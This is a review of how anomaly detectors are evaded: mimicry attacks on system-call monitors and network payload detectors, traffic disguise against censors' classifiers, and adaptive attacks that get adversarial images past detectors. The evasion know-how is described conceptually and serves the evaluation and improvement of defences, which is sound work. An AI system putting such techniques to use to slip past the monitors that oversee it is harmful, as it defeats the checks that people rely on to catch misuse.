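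In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) counted 128 padding calls used to disguise an attack of eight calls.

Wagner and Soto acknowledged that their experiment was limited. They checked the trace against the record with a separate, stricter detector, but they never turned it into a working exploit or ran it on a machine that pH protected. They tested one attack on one program, with one operating system, one configuration and one detector. They also did not measure how accurately an intruder could predict the record on someone else's machine, or how often a security hole gives an intruder enough control and room to make such a long series of calls. In their view, the results showed that a risk existed but not how large it was.

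Tan, Killourhy and Maxion independently reached similar conclusions in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (2002), which presented a systematic method for finding a detector's weaknesses and altering common attacks so that the detector no longer flagged them.

### How different are the records at different sites?

In their 2008 review, Forrest and colleagues argued that mimicry would be harder in practice than in theory. The intruder must be able to inject code, and the vulnerability may not leave room for a long disguised attack. The steps before the disguised part may also look abnormal.

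The review also disputed how well an intruder can guess the record. When the group compared records of the same printing program at MIT and the University of New Mexico, only 29% of the windows in the MIT record also appeared in the New Mexico record. A trace built for one site might therefore fail at the other. This seems to contradict Wagner and Soto, who expected machines with the same operating system and settings to have similar records.

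The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In another comparison, the same programs on three machines with the same version of the operating system differed in only 22–25% of their entries. The intruder doesn't need the whole record either. Wagner and Soto suggested using only the behaviour common to several machines of the same type. A trace built entirely from windows in that common behaviour would pass at any site that shared them. In 2008 Forrest and colleagues wrote that nobody had thoroughly investigated whether the common part is usually large enough.

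They did concede the main point, that an intruder who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any monitor of system calls if the monitor is the only defence.

### Recording more about each call

Most proposed improvements make A smaller by checking more features. Wagner and Soto suggested checking each call's arguments and whether the call succeeded, and keeping the record as small and precise as possible.

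Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that looks only at arguments and ignores the order of the calls. It learns several properties of normal arguments, such as the length of file names and the mix of characters in them, and combines the results into one score. For length, it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its average. If normal values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, an argument of length l greater than μ receives the probability

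p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

Suppose file names average 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 10. A name with 330 characters receives a probability of 100/90,000, or about 0.1%, and looks suspicious. Padding cannot help the intruder, because it only makes the name longer. But any name of average length or shorter receives a probability of 1, so this check does not flag a harmful request with a short, ordinary name.

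Padding calls often have strange arguments. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, report that an earlier argument-based detector from the same research group caught Wagner and Soto's attack for this reason. Mutz and colleagues acknowledged that such a detector works only if the attack affects the arguments of system calls and those arguments differ substantially from normal ones. An intruder who can do harm with ordinary-looking arguments will still get through. The extra checks also slow detection, by a factor of four to ten in one system that combined call sequences with arguments.

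Other designers recorded where in the program each system call came from. A running program keeps a list, called the call stack, of the functions it has started but not finished. A detector can read this list at every system call and compare it with the lists recorded during training. An intruder's injected code would not normally produce a matching list.

Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how well anomaly detectors resist mimicry attacks. They trained detectors on four server programs, using between four and nine million system calls, then searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected trace that contained a standard attack. For one web server, a detector that checked the call stack and remembered one previous step forced the intruder to make at least 28 calls. When the detector remembered two or more steps, no trace containing the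 attack could go undetected.

That is a stronger result than showing that a detector caught a few known attacks, because the search covered every possible amount of padding, but it applied to only one attack and one set of training data. Gao and colleagues also showed that an intruder could forge the information on the call stack, which earlier designers had largely assumed to be genuine. However, the forgery makes the attack code longer, sometimes too long for the space available.

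Automation then reduced the work these attacks required. In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) built a tool that let an intruder make each system call in a context that these improved detectors classified as normal. They used it to exploit three vulnerable programs without being detected by the most advanced monitors of the time. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) responded in *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* with a defence that uses a graph of the possible execution paths through a program's functions.

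### Learning from the code instead of from behaviour

A graph of this kind can also replace the record of normal behaviour. The designer analyses the program's code to work out every route the program could take, and the detector raises an alarm when the running program leaves the graph. In normal use the program stays on the graph, even when it does something for the first time, so the detector produces virtually no false alarms. Adding call-stack information also rules out most of the impossible routes that mimicry attacks depend on.

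Inoue and Somayaji pointed out that this approach misses many attacks. The graph includes routes that the code allows but nobody takes in normal use, and these attacks follow those routes. Most of the attacks that Forrest and colleagues tested in 1996 misused rare features or mistakes already in the code. Only one of the successful attacks injected new code, and it was the only one that an intruder could reasonably have disguised by mimicry and the only one that a detector based on the program's code could reasonably have caught.

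Their general argument uses the same kind of sets as Wagner and Soto's. If two detectors measure the same features, the graph contains everything in the learned record. The graph therefore gives a larger A and lets through at least as many attacks. A designer can make A smaller by measuring more features. But with a learned record, more features require more training and cause more false alarms, because ordinary behaviour has more ways to look new.

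Inoue and Somayaji concluded that researchers were paying too much attention to mimicry, and that false alarms and the range of attacks covered mattered at least as much. They thought that few organisations used anomaly detectors because the detectors needed training and people expected many false alarms, not because of mimicry. Somayaji had a stake in the question because he had helped to build pH, but the argument is a good one, especially since even a low false positive rate can hide the genuine alarms among false ones when attacks are rare. Inoue and Somayaji recommended combining several simple detectors that watch different features, each tuned to produce few false alarms. Sana Security used different layers in a commercial product. The first blocked code injection, which most of these mimicry attacks need, and the second monitored system calls that changed files.

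### Matching the bytes in network traffic

Detectors that watch network traffic have gone through a similar cycle. Computers send data in packets made up of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. PAYL, a detector from Columbia University, learned how often each byte value appeared in normal packets of a given length. It scored new packets by their distance from that pattern, giving more weight to byte values whose frequency normally varied little. PAYL caught typical worms of the time, which often contained long runs of a single character.

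Attackers could already evade detectors that look for a fixed signature by changing a worm's appearance in every copy, but the copies did not look like normal traffic. In 2006, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, introduced attacks that change their appearance to match the profile of normal traffic. The paper classes them as a kind of mimicry attack and reports that they effectively evaded detectors based on byte frequencies.

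An attacker can evade a detector that only checks letter proportions by adding padding. Suppose normal packets contain 50% e, 40% t and 10% z, and the attacker needs to send eight z's and two e's. On their own, these letters are 80% z. If the attacker adds 38 e's and 32 t's, the packet has 80 letters in exactly the normal proportions, so the detector can't distinguish it from a normal packet, even though seven-eighths of it is padding.

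Real attacks are harder to disguise, because the attacker must also include the code that unpacks the attack, and packets have a maximum size. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the best possible match to a normal traffic profile is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty gave defenders little protection, because attackers don't need the best possible match. Fogla and Lee showed how to translate the problem into forms that existing software could solve nearly optimally.

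The group behind PAYL had expected attacks of this sort. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, replaced byte frequencies with a record of short runs of consecutive bytes, much as Forrest's detector records runs of system calls. Anagram does not count how often each run appears. Its basic score is the share of runs in a packet that never appeared in training:

score = number of new runs / total number of runs

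There are so many possible runs of bytes that most are too rare to count accurately, so recording how often each one appears can work worse than recording only whether it appears. Anagram, trained on 90 hours of traffic from a university web server and using runs of five bytes, caught every test attack with a false positive rate of 0.006%. The version that counted frequencies had a false positive rate of 0.089% when it caught every attack.

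Anagram also caught a blended worm of the type that evaded PAYL, because the worm's padding had the right bytes in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues then disguised the attack better by padding it with long web addresses from the target's own site. At least 15–20% of the runs in each packet still belonged to the attack code, and Anagram caught every version. In the worst case, detecting them all required accepting a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which would have produced roughly ten false alarms an hour on that server.

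### Anagram's secret mask

An attacker who knows how Anagram works can still add so much normal content that the share of new runs falls below the threshold. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues gave each detector a secret, randomly chosen mask that divides every packet into two parts. The detector scores the parts separately and keeps the higher score.

Suppose a packet contains 200 runs, of which 20 are new, and the threshold is 15%. The packet as a whole scores 10% and passes. But if the mask puts 18 of the new runs in a part with 100 runs, that part scores 18% and raises an alarm. The attacker doesn't know where the divisions fall, so they can't plan the padding around them.

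A drawback of the mask is that cutting up a packet destroys runs of bytes that cross a division. A completely random mask performed poorly. Masks that split the packet into two parts using blocks of at least ten bytes, with neither part more than twice the size of the other, worked much better. On average they produced about as many false alarms as the ordinary version, although the number varied more, depending on the mask.

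Wang and colleagues also considered an extreme attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch every such packet, the detector would have to raise an alarm at almost any new run, which would flag between 10% and 25% of all packets. They argued that even this could be useful if, instead of alerting a person, Anagram sent the flagged packets to a closely watched copy of the server, which would process them and show whether they did any harm. This design is reasonable, but the final decision then depends on observing harm, and Anagram only reduces the number of packets to examine.

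Like other detectors that learn from live traffic, Anagram depends on clean training data. If an attack gets into that data, Anagram treats the attack's byte sequences as normal, no matter how rarely they appear. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering the training traffic against a collection of known attacks. The filter can also remove some unidentified attacks, since new attacks often reuse old code, but it will miss those that have little in common with the collection.

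### When both sides retrain

Encryption now hides the contents of most packets from outside observers, so many newer systems classify traffic by the packets' size, direction and timing. Some use only the first few packets of a connection to keep up with a large network.

Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, studied how well a user can disguise traffic from such a classifier when a censor uses it to block certain applications. The detector belongs to the censor, and the user may have a good reason to evade it. The censor looks at the first 30 packets at most. The user, helped by a relay beyond the censor's reach, can enlarge or delay packets but cannot shrink them or send them before the application produces them. The disguise succeeds only if the classifier mistakes the traffic for one particular permitted application.

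The NetGuise model learns to pad and delay packets by training against substitute classifiers. Its success depended heavily on how much information it had in advance.

| Dataset | All early packets known in advance | Only past packets known |
|---|---|---|
| VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% |

The right-hand column applies to a real user sending live traffic, who has to send each packet before the later ones are available. Wu and colleagues treat the other setting as an upper limit on what a disguise could achieve. Even the 5.6% result was slightly better than the strongest competing method's 4.1%.

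NetGuise was also tested with both sides adapting. The censor retrained its classifier on disguised traffic, NetGuise retrained in response, and the cycle repeated for four rounds. At the end, 43.5% of disguises still succeeded, compared with 17.8% for the strongest competing method. This shows that retraining alone may still let many disguises through when the other side also learns. However, NetGuise knew all the early packets in advance in this test, so the result doesn't show that it would do as well on live traffic against a censor that keeps retraining.

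Changing what the classifier measured helped more directly. Evasion fell substantially when the censor watched more packets, and when it relied less on features the user could easily alter. In earlier work on system calls, Gao and colleagues also made evasion harder by having the detector check information that was difficult to forge and track more steps.

### Graphs of activity across a whole computer

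Monitoring a single program's system calls misses the connections between programs. An operating system can log which files each program read, which programs it started and which network addresses it contacted. Together, these records form a provenance graph, which shows how one event led to another across a whole computer. A detector can learn what these graphs look like in normal use and flag unusual graphs or unusual parts of them.

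Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, showed that mimicry can also defeat detectors that use such graphs, even though a graph contains far more information than a window of six calls. On public datasets, their attacks evaded a group of published detectors every time. The intruder left the harmful actions unchanged and added activity that resembled the behaviour of ordinary programs. They also showed that the method was feasible in a live attack, which Wagner and Soto had not done.

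The extra information did not help enough because the detectors did not use all of it. A provenance graph can be enormous, so a detector typically reduces it to a summary, such as a count of the small patterns in the graph. An intruder then has to match only the summary, just as the blended worms had to match only byte frequencies.

### Intruders who use ordinary tools

Some intruders need little disguise because they work mostly with software already on the victim's computers. Security specialists call this "living off the land". Administrators use the same tools every day to inspect machines, copy files and manage accounts, so running one is not suspicious in itself.

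In May 2023, security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint advisory about Volt Typhoon, a group they linked to the Chinese state. They warned that the group used built-in administration tools to blend in with normal activity, and that default logging would record only part of what it did. In a February 2024 advisory, US agencies and their partners reported that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years.

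These advisories describe real intrusions, while most of the research above was done in laboratories. They do not show that the intruders had studied an anomaly detector or worked out how to match its record of normal behavior. An intruder who logs in with a stolen account and runs standard tools may look normal without doing either, much like the masquerading user whom Forrest and colleagues expected to miss in 1996.

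An intruder who uses ordinary tools may still behave differently from an administrator, for example by using them at an odd hour, from an unfamiliar machine, or on files that the account's real owner never opens. The guidance that accompanied the 2024 advisory therefore recommended that organisations keep detailed logs in a separate, central place, learn what their users and administrators normally do, and compare new activity with that baseline. It also recommended restricting what each account may do, which limits the damage even when the comparison reveals nothing unusual.

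## Detectors of adversarial examples in image classifiers

Wagner and Soto's intruder had to find a harmful trace that the detector would accept. An attacker who alters an image has a similar task but more freedom, because they can change thousands of pixel values slightly and use gradient descent to find which changes help.

Researchers turned to detection after a more ambitious plan had failed. They had first tried to build classifiers that give the right answer on adversarial examples, and by 2017 no defence had managed it. Recognising a tampered image looked easier than reading it correctly. A detector in a car doesn't need to know what an altered road sign really says. It only has to notice that something is wrong. (A later proof, covered in the next section, shows that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than they seem.)

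The plan depended on adversarial examples having some property that natural images lack, and on attackers being unable to remove it.

### Ten detectors and four approaches

Carlini and Wagner tested that assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They used the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples.

| Approach | Detectors | What raises suspicion |
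|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | 3 | Anything a neural network can learn from examples of ordinary and adversarial images |
| Principal components | 3 | Patterns of pixels or features that ordinary images barely use |
| Distribution tests | 2 | Distance from a collection of ordinary images |
| Randomisation or blurring | 2 | An answer that changes when something disturbs the classifier or the image |

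To simulate an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, an evaluator searches for a small change that makes the classifier wrong, then checks whether the detector notices. To simulate an informed attacker, the evaluator adds the detector to the goal of the search. In its general form, the search tries to minimise one total:

total = classifier term + λ × detector term

The classifier term falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, and the detector term, weighted by λ, falls as the image looks more ordinary to the detector. Many evaluators set a maximum perturbation size for this search. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change to each image that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and reported the average size.

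The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. On MNIST, the average change needed to fool an unprotected classifier had a size of 2.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is the same size as changing all 784 pixels by about 7% of the range. A useful detector would force the attacker to make a larger, more visible change.

### Second classifiers

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about the extra class, and classified half of the rest correctly. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

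The attacker didn't need the defender's exact model either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one model on each half, and attacked the second model using only the first. The attack worked 98% of the time, with changes to the images only 4% larger than those the same method needed against an unprotected classifier.

Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a second network to the classifier's inner layers, so that it could use the classifier's processing of an image as input. It detected 99% of images from two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, and the best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the images, with a false positive rate of 28%. An attacker who knew about the detector evaded it by making changes 34% larger than those in the attack that didn't account for it,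 and these larger changes were still too small to see.

Second classifiers did worst of the four approaches, perhaps because the second network is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the first.

### Principal components and the black borders of MNIST

Principal component analysis describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns. The first patterns capture the largest differences among the training images, and the last ones capture differences so slight that their weights are close to zero for ordinary images. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that these last weights were unusually large for adversarial images of digits, and proposed using this to detect them.

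Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result on MNIST and looked for its cause. MNIST digits are centered on a black background, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns mainly describe those pixels and together account for less than 10^−30 of the variance in the training images. The attack slightly changed pixels everywhere, including at the border, so its images contained patterns that real digits almost never contain.

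The detector had therefore picked up a quirk of how the dataset was prepared. CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, and the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared on that dataset. Even on MNIST, an informed attacker could avoid the detector by leaving the border unchanged. This barely limits the attack, because the border does not make a digit look like a 3 or an 8.

Another defence discarded the later patterns before classifying the image. Keeping only the first 25 of the 784 patterns made one type of network nearly three times harder to fool. But that network was a poor baseline because it was unusually easy to fool. Even with the defence, it was less robust than almost any unprotected standard convolutional network, the usual type for images.

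The third detector in this group examined the patterns in each inner layer of the classifier and rejected an image if any layer looked suspicious. Its designers had reported catching 80% of adversarial images at the first layer with no false positives. Against a stronger attack on MNIST, the first layer caught 62% of adversarial images, with a false positive rate of 37%. Because false positives accumulated across layers, the complete detector rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

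### Distribution tests

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of images using a measure of similarity between pairs:

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To decide whether a result is large enough to matter, the tester shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time. If the sets really differ, the original result should be larger than nearly all the results from the shuffled sets.

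The version of the test that Carlini and Wagner evaluated could not distinguish adversarial from ordinary digits in sets of 100, or adversarial from ordinary CIFAR-10 images in sets of 10,000, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it. Gao and colleagues later showed that better versions of the test do find a difference, so the failure was not evidence that the two kinds of image are statistically indistinguishable.

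The other distribution test, kernel density estimation, scores images one at a time. Reuben Feinman and colleagues took the features that the classifier computes in its last hidden layer and measured how close they lie to those of training images in the class the classifier has chosen:

score(x) = average over training images s of exp(−distance(x, s)² / σ²)

The constant σ controls how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A low score means few training images are nearby and raises an alarm.

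This detector was the best on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it raised the average change an informed attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as a more likely member of its new class than the original did of the correct class in 80% of cases. Changing the detection threshold could not fix this, because the score usually ranked the two images in the wrong order.

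Keeping the defender's training data secret didn't help on MNIST. An attacker who had only 5% of MNIST's training data, none of which the defender used, succeeded with changes of the same size.

### Randomisation and blurring

Feinman and colleagues also proposed running the classifier repeatedly on the same image, each time with a different random selection of its internal units switched off (dropout). The detector measures the total variation in the answers across runs and flags the image if it is large. It caught 75% of attacks not designed to evade it on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

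Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade the dropout detector failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack directly penalised disagreement between random versions of the classifier, but the penalty varied so widely that no single weight worked throughout the search. They then searched for images that fooled many random versions at once, which leaves little disagreement to detect. This second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

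A less persistent evaluator might have stopped at 60% and reported that the detector was fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner warn more generally that the most obvious way to include a detector in the search often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

Dropout still made the attacker's job harder. The average change rose to 3.68 on MNIST and increased about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

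The last detector blurred each image by averaging every pixel with its neighbours. Blurring undid 80% of the weakest attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. But it only adds a calculation at the front of the classifier, so an attacker can include it in the search. When the attacker did this, the average change to the image did not increase.

### The overall result

Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors added no protection against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who ignored them. The informed attacker could evade all ten on CIFAR-10 with changes that people could not see.

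Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors themselves because the designers had not released their code, and they had particular trouble training Metzen's. This makes the results against unaware attackers less certain for some detectors, but it is unlikely to explain why informed attacks succeeded against all ten.

They concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" that separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. The word "known" matters because they had shown that ten proposed properties could be faked or didn't exist, which doesn't prove that no such property exists.

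### Defences that hide the gradient

After 2017, more researchers tested their defences with strong attacks, and some defences appeared to pass. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that many of these defences had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and gradient descent can't use it to find adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding.

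Athalye and colleagues called this an obfuscated gradient and described three causes. Operations such as rounding leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness in the defence makes a gradient from any single run misleading. Very long chains of calculation can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it too large to be useful.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of the defences used randomisation, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The researchers estimated the defence's gradient by averaging over many random runs, and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to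 zero.

One of the seven papers proposed detecting adversarial examples from the distances between an input and its neighbours. The detector's designers had attacked it and failed. But it could not detect adversarial images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. Their modest claims held up. The better known of the two, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

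The paper also lists signs that a defence may be hiding gradients:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses.

More steps, more information or a larger budget should never make an attacker weaker. Yet in one defence that used rounded brightness levels, accuracy was 80% against the designers' own full-knowledge attack but only 67% against images made for a different model. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the rounding.

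### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, nearly every new defence was tested against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, not for being easy to break.

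One of the thirteen was a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores for each class change. It works because standard attacks leave one of two traces. Some continue until the classifier is extremely confident in the wrong answer, more so than it is about ordinary images. Others stop as soon as the answer changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise can change the answer back. The detector looks for both traces, and Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

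An ordinary image lies between these extremes, so Tramèr and colleagues made their adversarial images imitate ordinary ones. They picked an untouched image from another class and searched for a small change that gave the image they were attacking the same class scores. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of them. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, flagged 10%. When the researchers also made the images resistant to noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the false positive rate.

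This closely resembles the mimicry attacks on intrusion detection systems, with an untouched image in place of a record of normal behaviour.

The designers of that detector had tested it against an attack adapted to random noise, but the attack still aimed for maximum confidence, which the detector also looked for. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often made this mistake, reusing an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without working out what the new one required. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. They claimed only that the published tests had not shown that the ideas behind the thirteen defences worked, not that the ideas were worthless.

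### When a combined goal misleads the evaluator

Even an attack that takes the detector into account can make a defence look more robust than it is. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identified a weakness in attacks that minimise the sum of a classifier term and a detector term. The attack has to fool the classifier and evade the detector, but the sum can be low when it does only one of these.

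Suppose a negative score means the attacker has met a condition, and the search is choosing between two images with these invented scores.

| Image | Classifier term | Detector term | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (classifier still correct) | −6 (looks very ordinary) | −5 | Attack fails |
| B | −1 (classifier fooled) | −1 (looks ordinary enough) | −2 | Attack succeeds |

The search selects A, which used most of its perturbation budget to look more ordinary than necessary. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. An evaluator who sees the search end at A may conclude that the detector works, even though the search could have found B. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues avoids this problem by working on one condition at a time and choosing steps that disturb the other as little as possible.

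They tried it on four previously unbroken detectors from leading conferences. In every case the classifier's accuracy fell to zero and the detector's AUROC fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

The largest reversal concerned the Honeypot defence, which plants weaknesses in a classifier during training. An attacker who follows the gradient should end up exploiting one of these weaknesses and produce an image that the detector recognises. The defence detected a simple one-step attack very well, with an AUROC of 0.994, and its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same limit on the size of the change to the image, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. The designers confirmed that the new images evaded detection.

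### What a convincing test includes

These studies give similar advice about how to judge a detector:

- **Finish the defence first.** Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that someone designs after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then fix a weakness, the new version needs a new attack.
- **Check that the goal matches success.** Tramèr and colleagues recommend goals for which a better score always means a stronger attack. The sum in the example above fails this requirement.
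- **Let the attack run.** Athalye and colleagues see no point in limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* they used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the search took to settle.
- **Try different methods.** An attack that only queries the model can succeed where gradients are misleading. Tramèr and colleagues criticised one paper for using only 20 to 40 steps and leaving out such attacks.
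- **Publish the code.** Carlini and Wagner point out that outsiders need it to check a claim.

No list of this kind can guarantee a sound result, because one working attack is enough to disprove a claim that a detector is robust, and that attack may be one nobody has thought of yet.

### Detectors from 2026

Recent papers follow much of this advice. *GraphRectify* (2026), which studies how to move a detector from one neural network to another, uses four attacks that all try to fool the classifier and the detector together. The attacks range from one step to 100. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that process both images and text, is tested against an attacker who knows the model, the type of detector and how its designers set the threshold. The attacker has slightly less than full knowledge, because they don't have the particular batch of clean images that the detector uses for comparison.

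Another kind of detector looks for series of suspiciously similar queries, which can reveal an attacker working out a change by trial and error. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a new detector of this kind stopped every attempt by two standard query-based attacks. Against an earlier detector, Blacklight, the same attacks had succeeded 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An adaptive attack did get past the new detector, but only by adding a lot of noise, which the researchers say defeats the purpose. That is reasonable if a person will look at the image, but less reassuring if only a machine will. Detectors like this also miss an attacker who develops the change on a substitute model and sends a single query.

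### A verifier trained against its own attackers

A more direct approach is to train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker keeps changing images to get past the detector and the defender keeps adjusting the detector to catch them.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, apply a similar idea to a pair of models. The first is an ordinary classifier, which stays fixed. The second, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the original labels to adversarial images that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier.

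When the system is in use, the classifier predicts a class and the verifier estimates the probability of that class. The suspicion score is one minus this probability. If the classifier predicts "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each class has a threshold chosen so that the system rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their own verifier and four older detectors, adapting the attack to each one. The table shows the bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial images that each detector accepted. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of animals and vehicles.

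| Dataset | Four older detectors (limit per pixel) | Verifier (limit per pixel) | Verifier (limit on total change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 97–99% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 99.7–100% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Each pixel could change by at most 8/255, the same limit as in training. The AUROC of Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score, one of the older detectors, fell to 0.03 on CIFAR-10, which means it almost always scored adversarial images as more normal than real ones.

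The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. Nearly all the protection on CIFAR-10 came from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, the bypass rate rose from 53.8% for the complete verifier to 99.8%.

The method's other main idea contributed much less. While creating the training images, the researchers used stored patterns, which they call activation signatures, to make the images resemble genuine members of the wrong class inside the network. This helped the verifier classify ordinary images but slightly weakened detection. The average bypass rate on CIFAR-10 was 57.2% with the signatures and 51.1% without them.

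The attacks were reasonably strong, with 80 steps in the main tests and 160 in the test that limited the total change. The bypass rate barely differed among three attacks with the per-pixel limit, two of which were not used to train the verifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as a sign that the verifier learned something general about such attacks. This is fairly weak evidence, because all three attacks search for images in much the same way and under the same limit.

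When the limit changed (last column), the verifier missed about 95% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of the difference, because the limit on total change was 3.0 for every dataset. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a total of only about 1.7, so the new limit allowed much larger changes than the verifier had trained on. An STL-10 image at its original size has nine times as many values, which raises that total to about 5.2 and makes the new limit tighter than the old one. The good result on STL-10 may therefore be weak evidence of how well the verifier handles an unfamiliar kind of attack.

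The verifier is clearly better than the older detectors, but it still misses more than half of the adversarial images in the setting it was trained for. At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, it catches only 22% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. An attacker with full knowledge can also check in advance which images will pass.

### USAD and the strength of its attacks

USAD, the test by Zhou and colleagues for whole batches of images, combines two measurements of the classifier's features. The first is their spread, defined as one minus the average similarity between pairs of images. If the average similarity is 0.6 for ordinary images and 0.4 for a new batch, the spread is 0.4 for the ordinary images and 0.6 for the batch. For the second measurement, USAD adds random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features change, because those of adversarial images tend to be less stable.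 It then shuffles images between the ordinary set and the new batch, as the MMD test does, to determine whether the differences are large enough to raise an alarm, with a false positive rate of 5%.

Zhou and colleagues tested each measurement against an attacker who knew about it. The table shows the share of adversarial batches detected at a budget of 4/255.

| Test | Unaware attacker, 10 images | Informed attacker, 10 images | Informed attacker, 50 images |
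|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Response to noise only | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The spread was a better measurement than the response to noise against an unaware attacker. It was worse against an informed attacker, who could easily correct the spread but found it harder to fake the response to noise while still fooling the classifier. Larger batches helped in every case, as expected when observations are pooled.

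However, the informed attacks in this table took only five steps, far fewer than the 100 to 10,000 that Athalye and colleagues used, and fewer even than the 20 to 40 that Tramèr and colleagues thought too few. The 82% and 100% figures show that USAD withstands a brief attack, but they may be poor evidence of how well it withstands a longer one.

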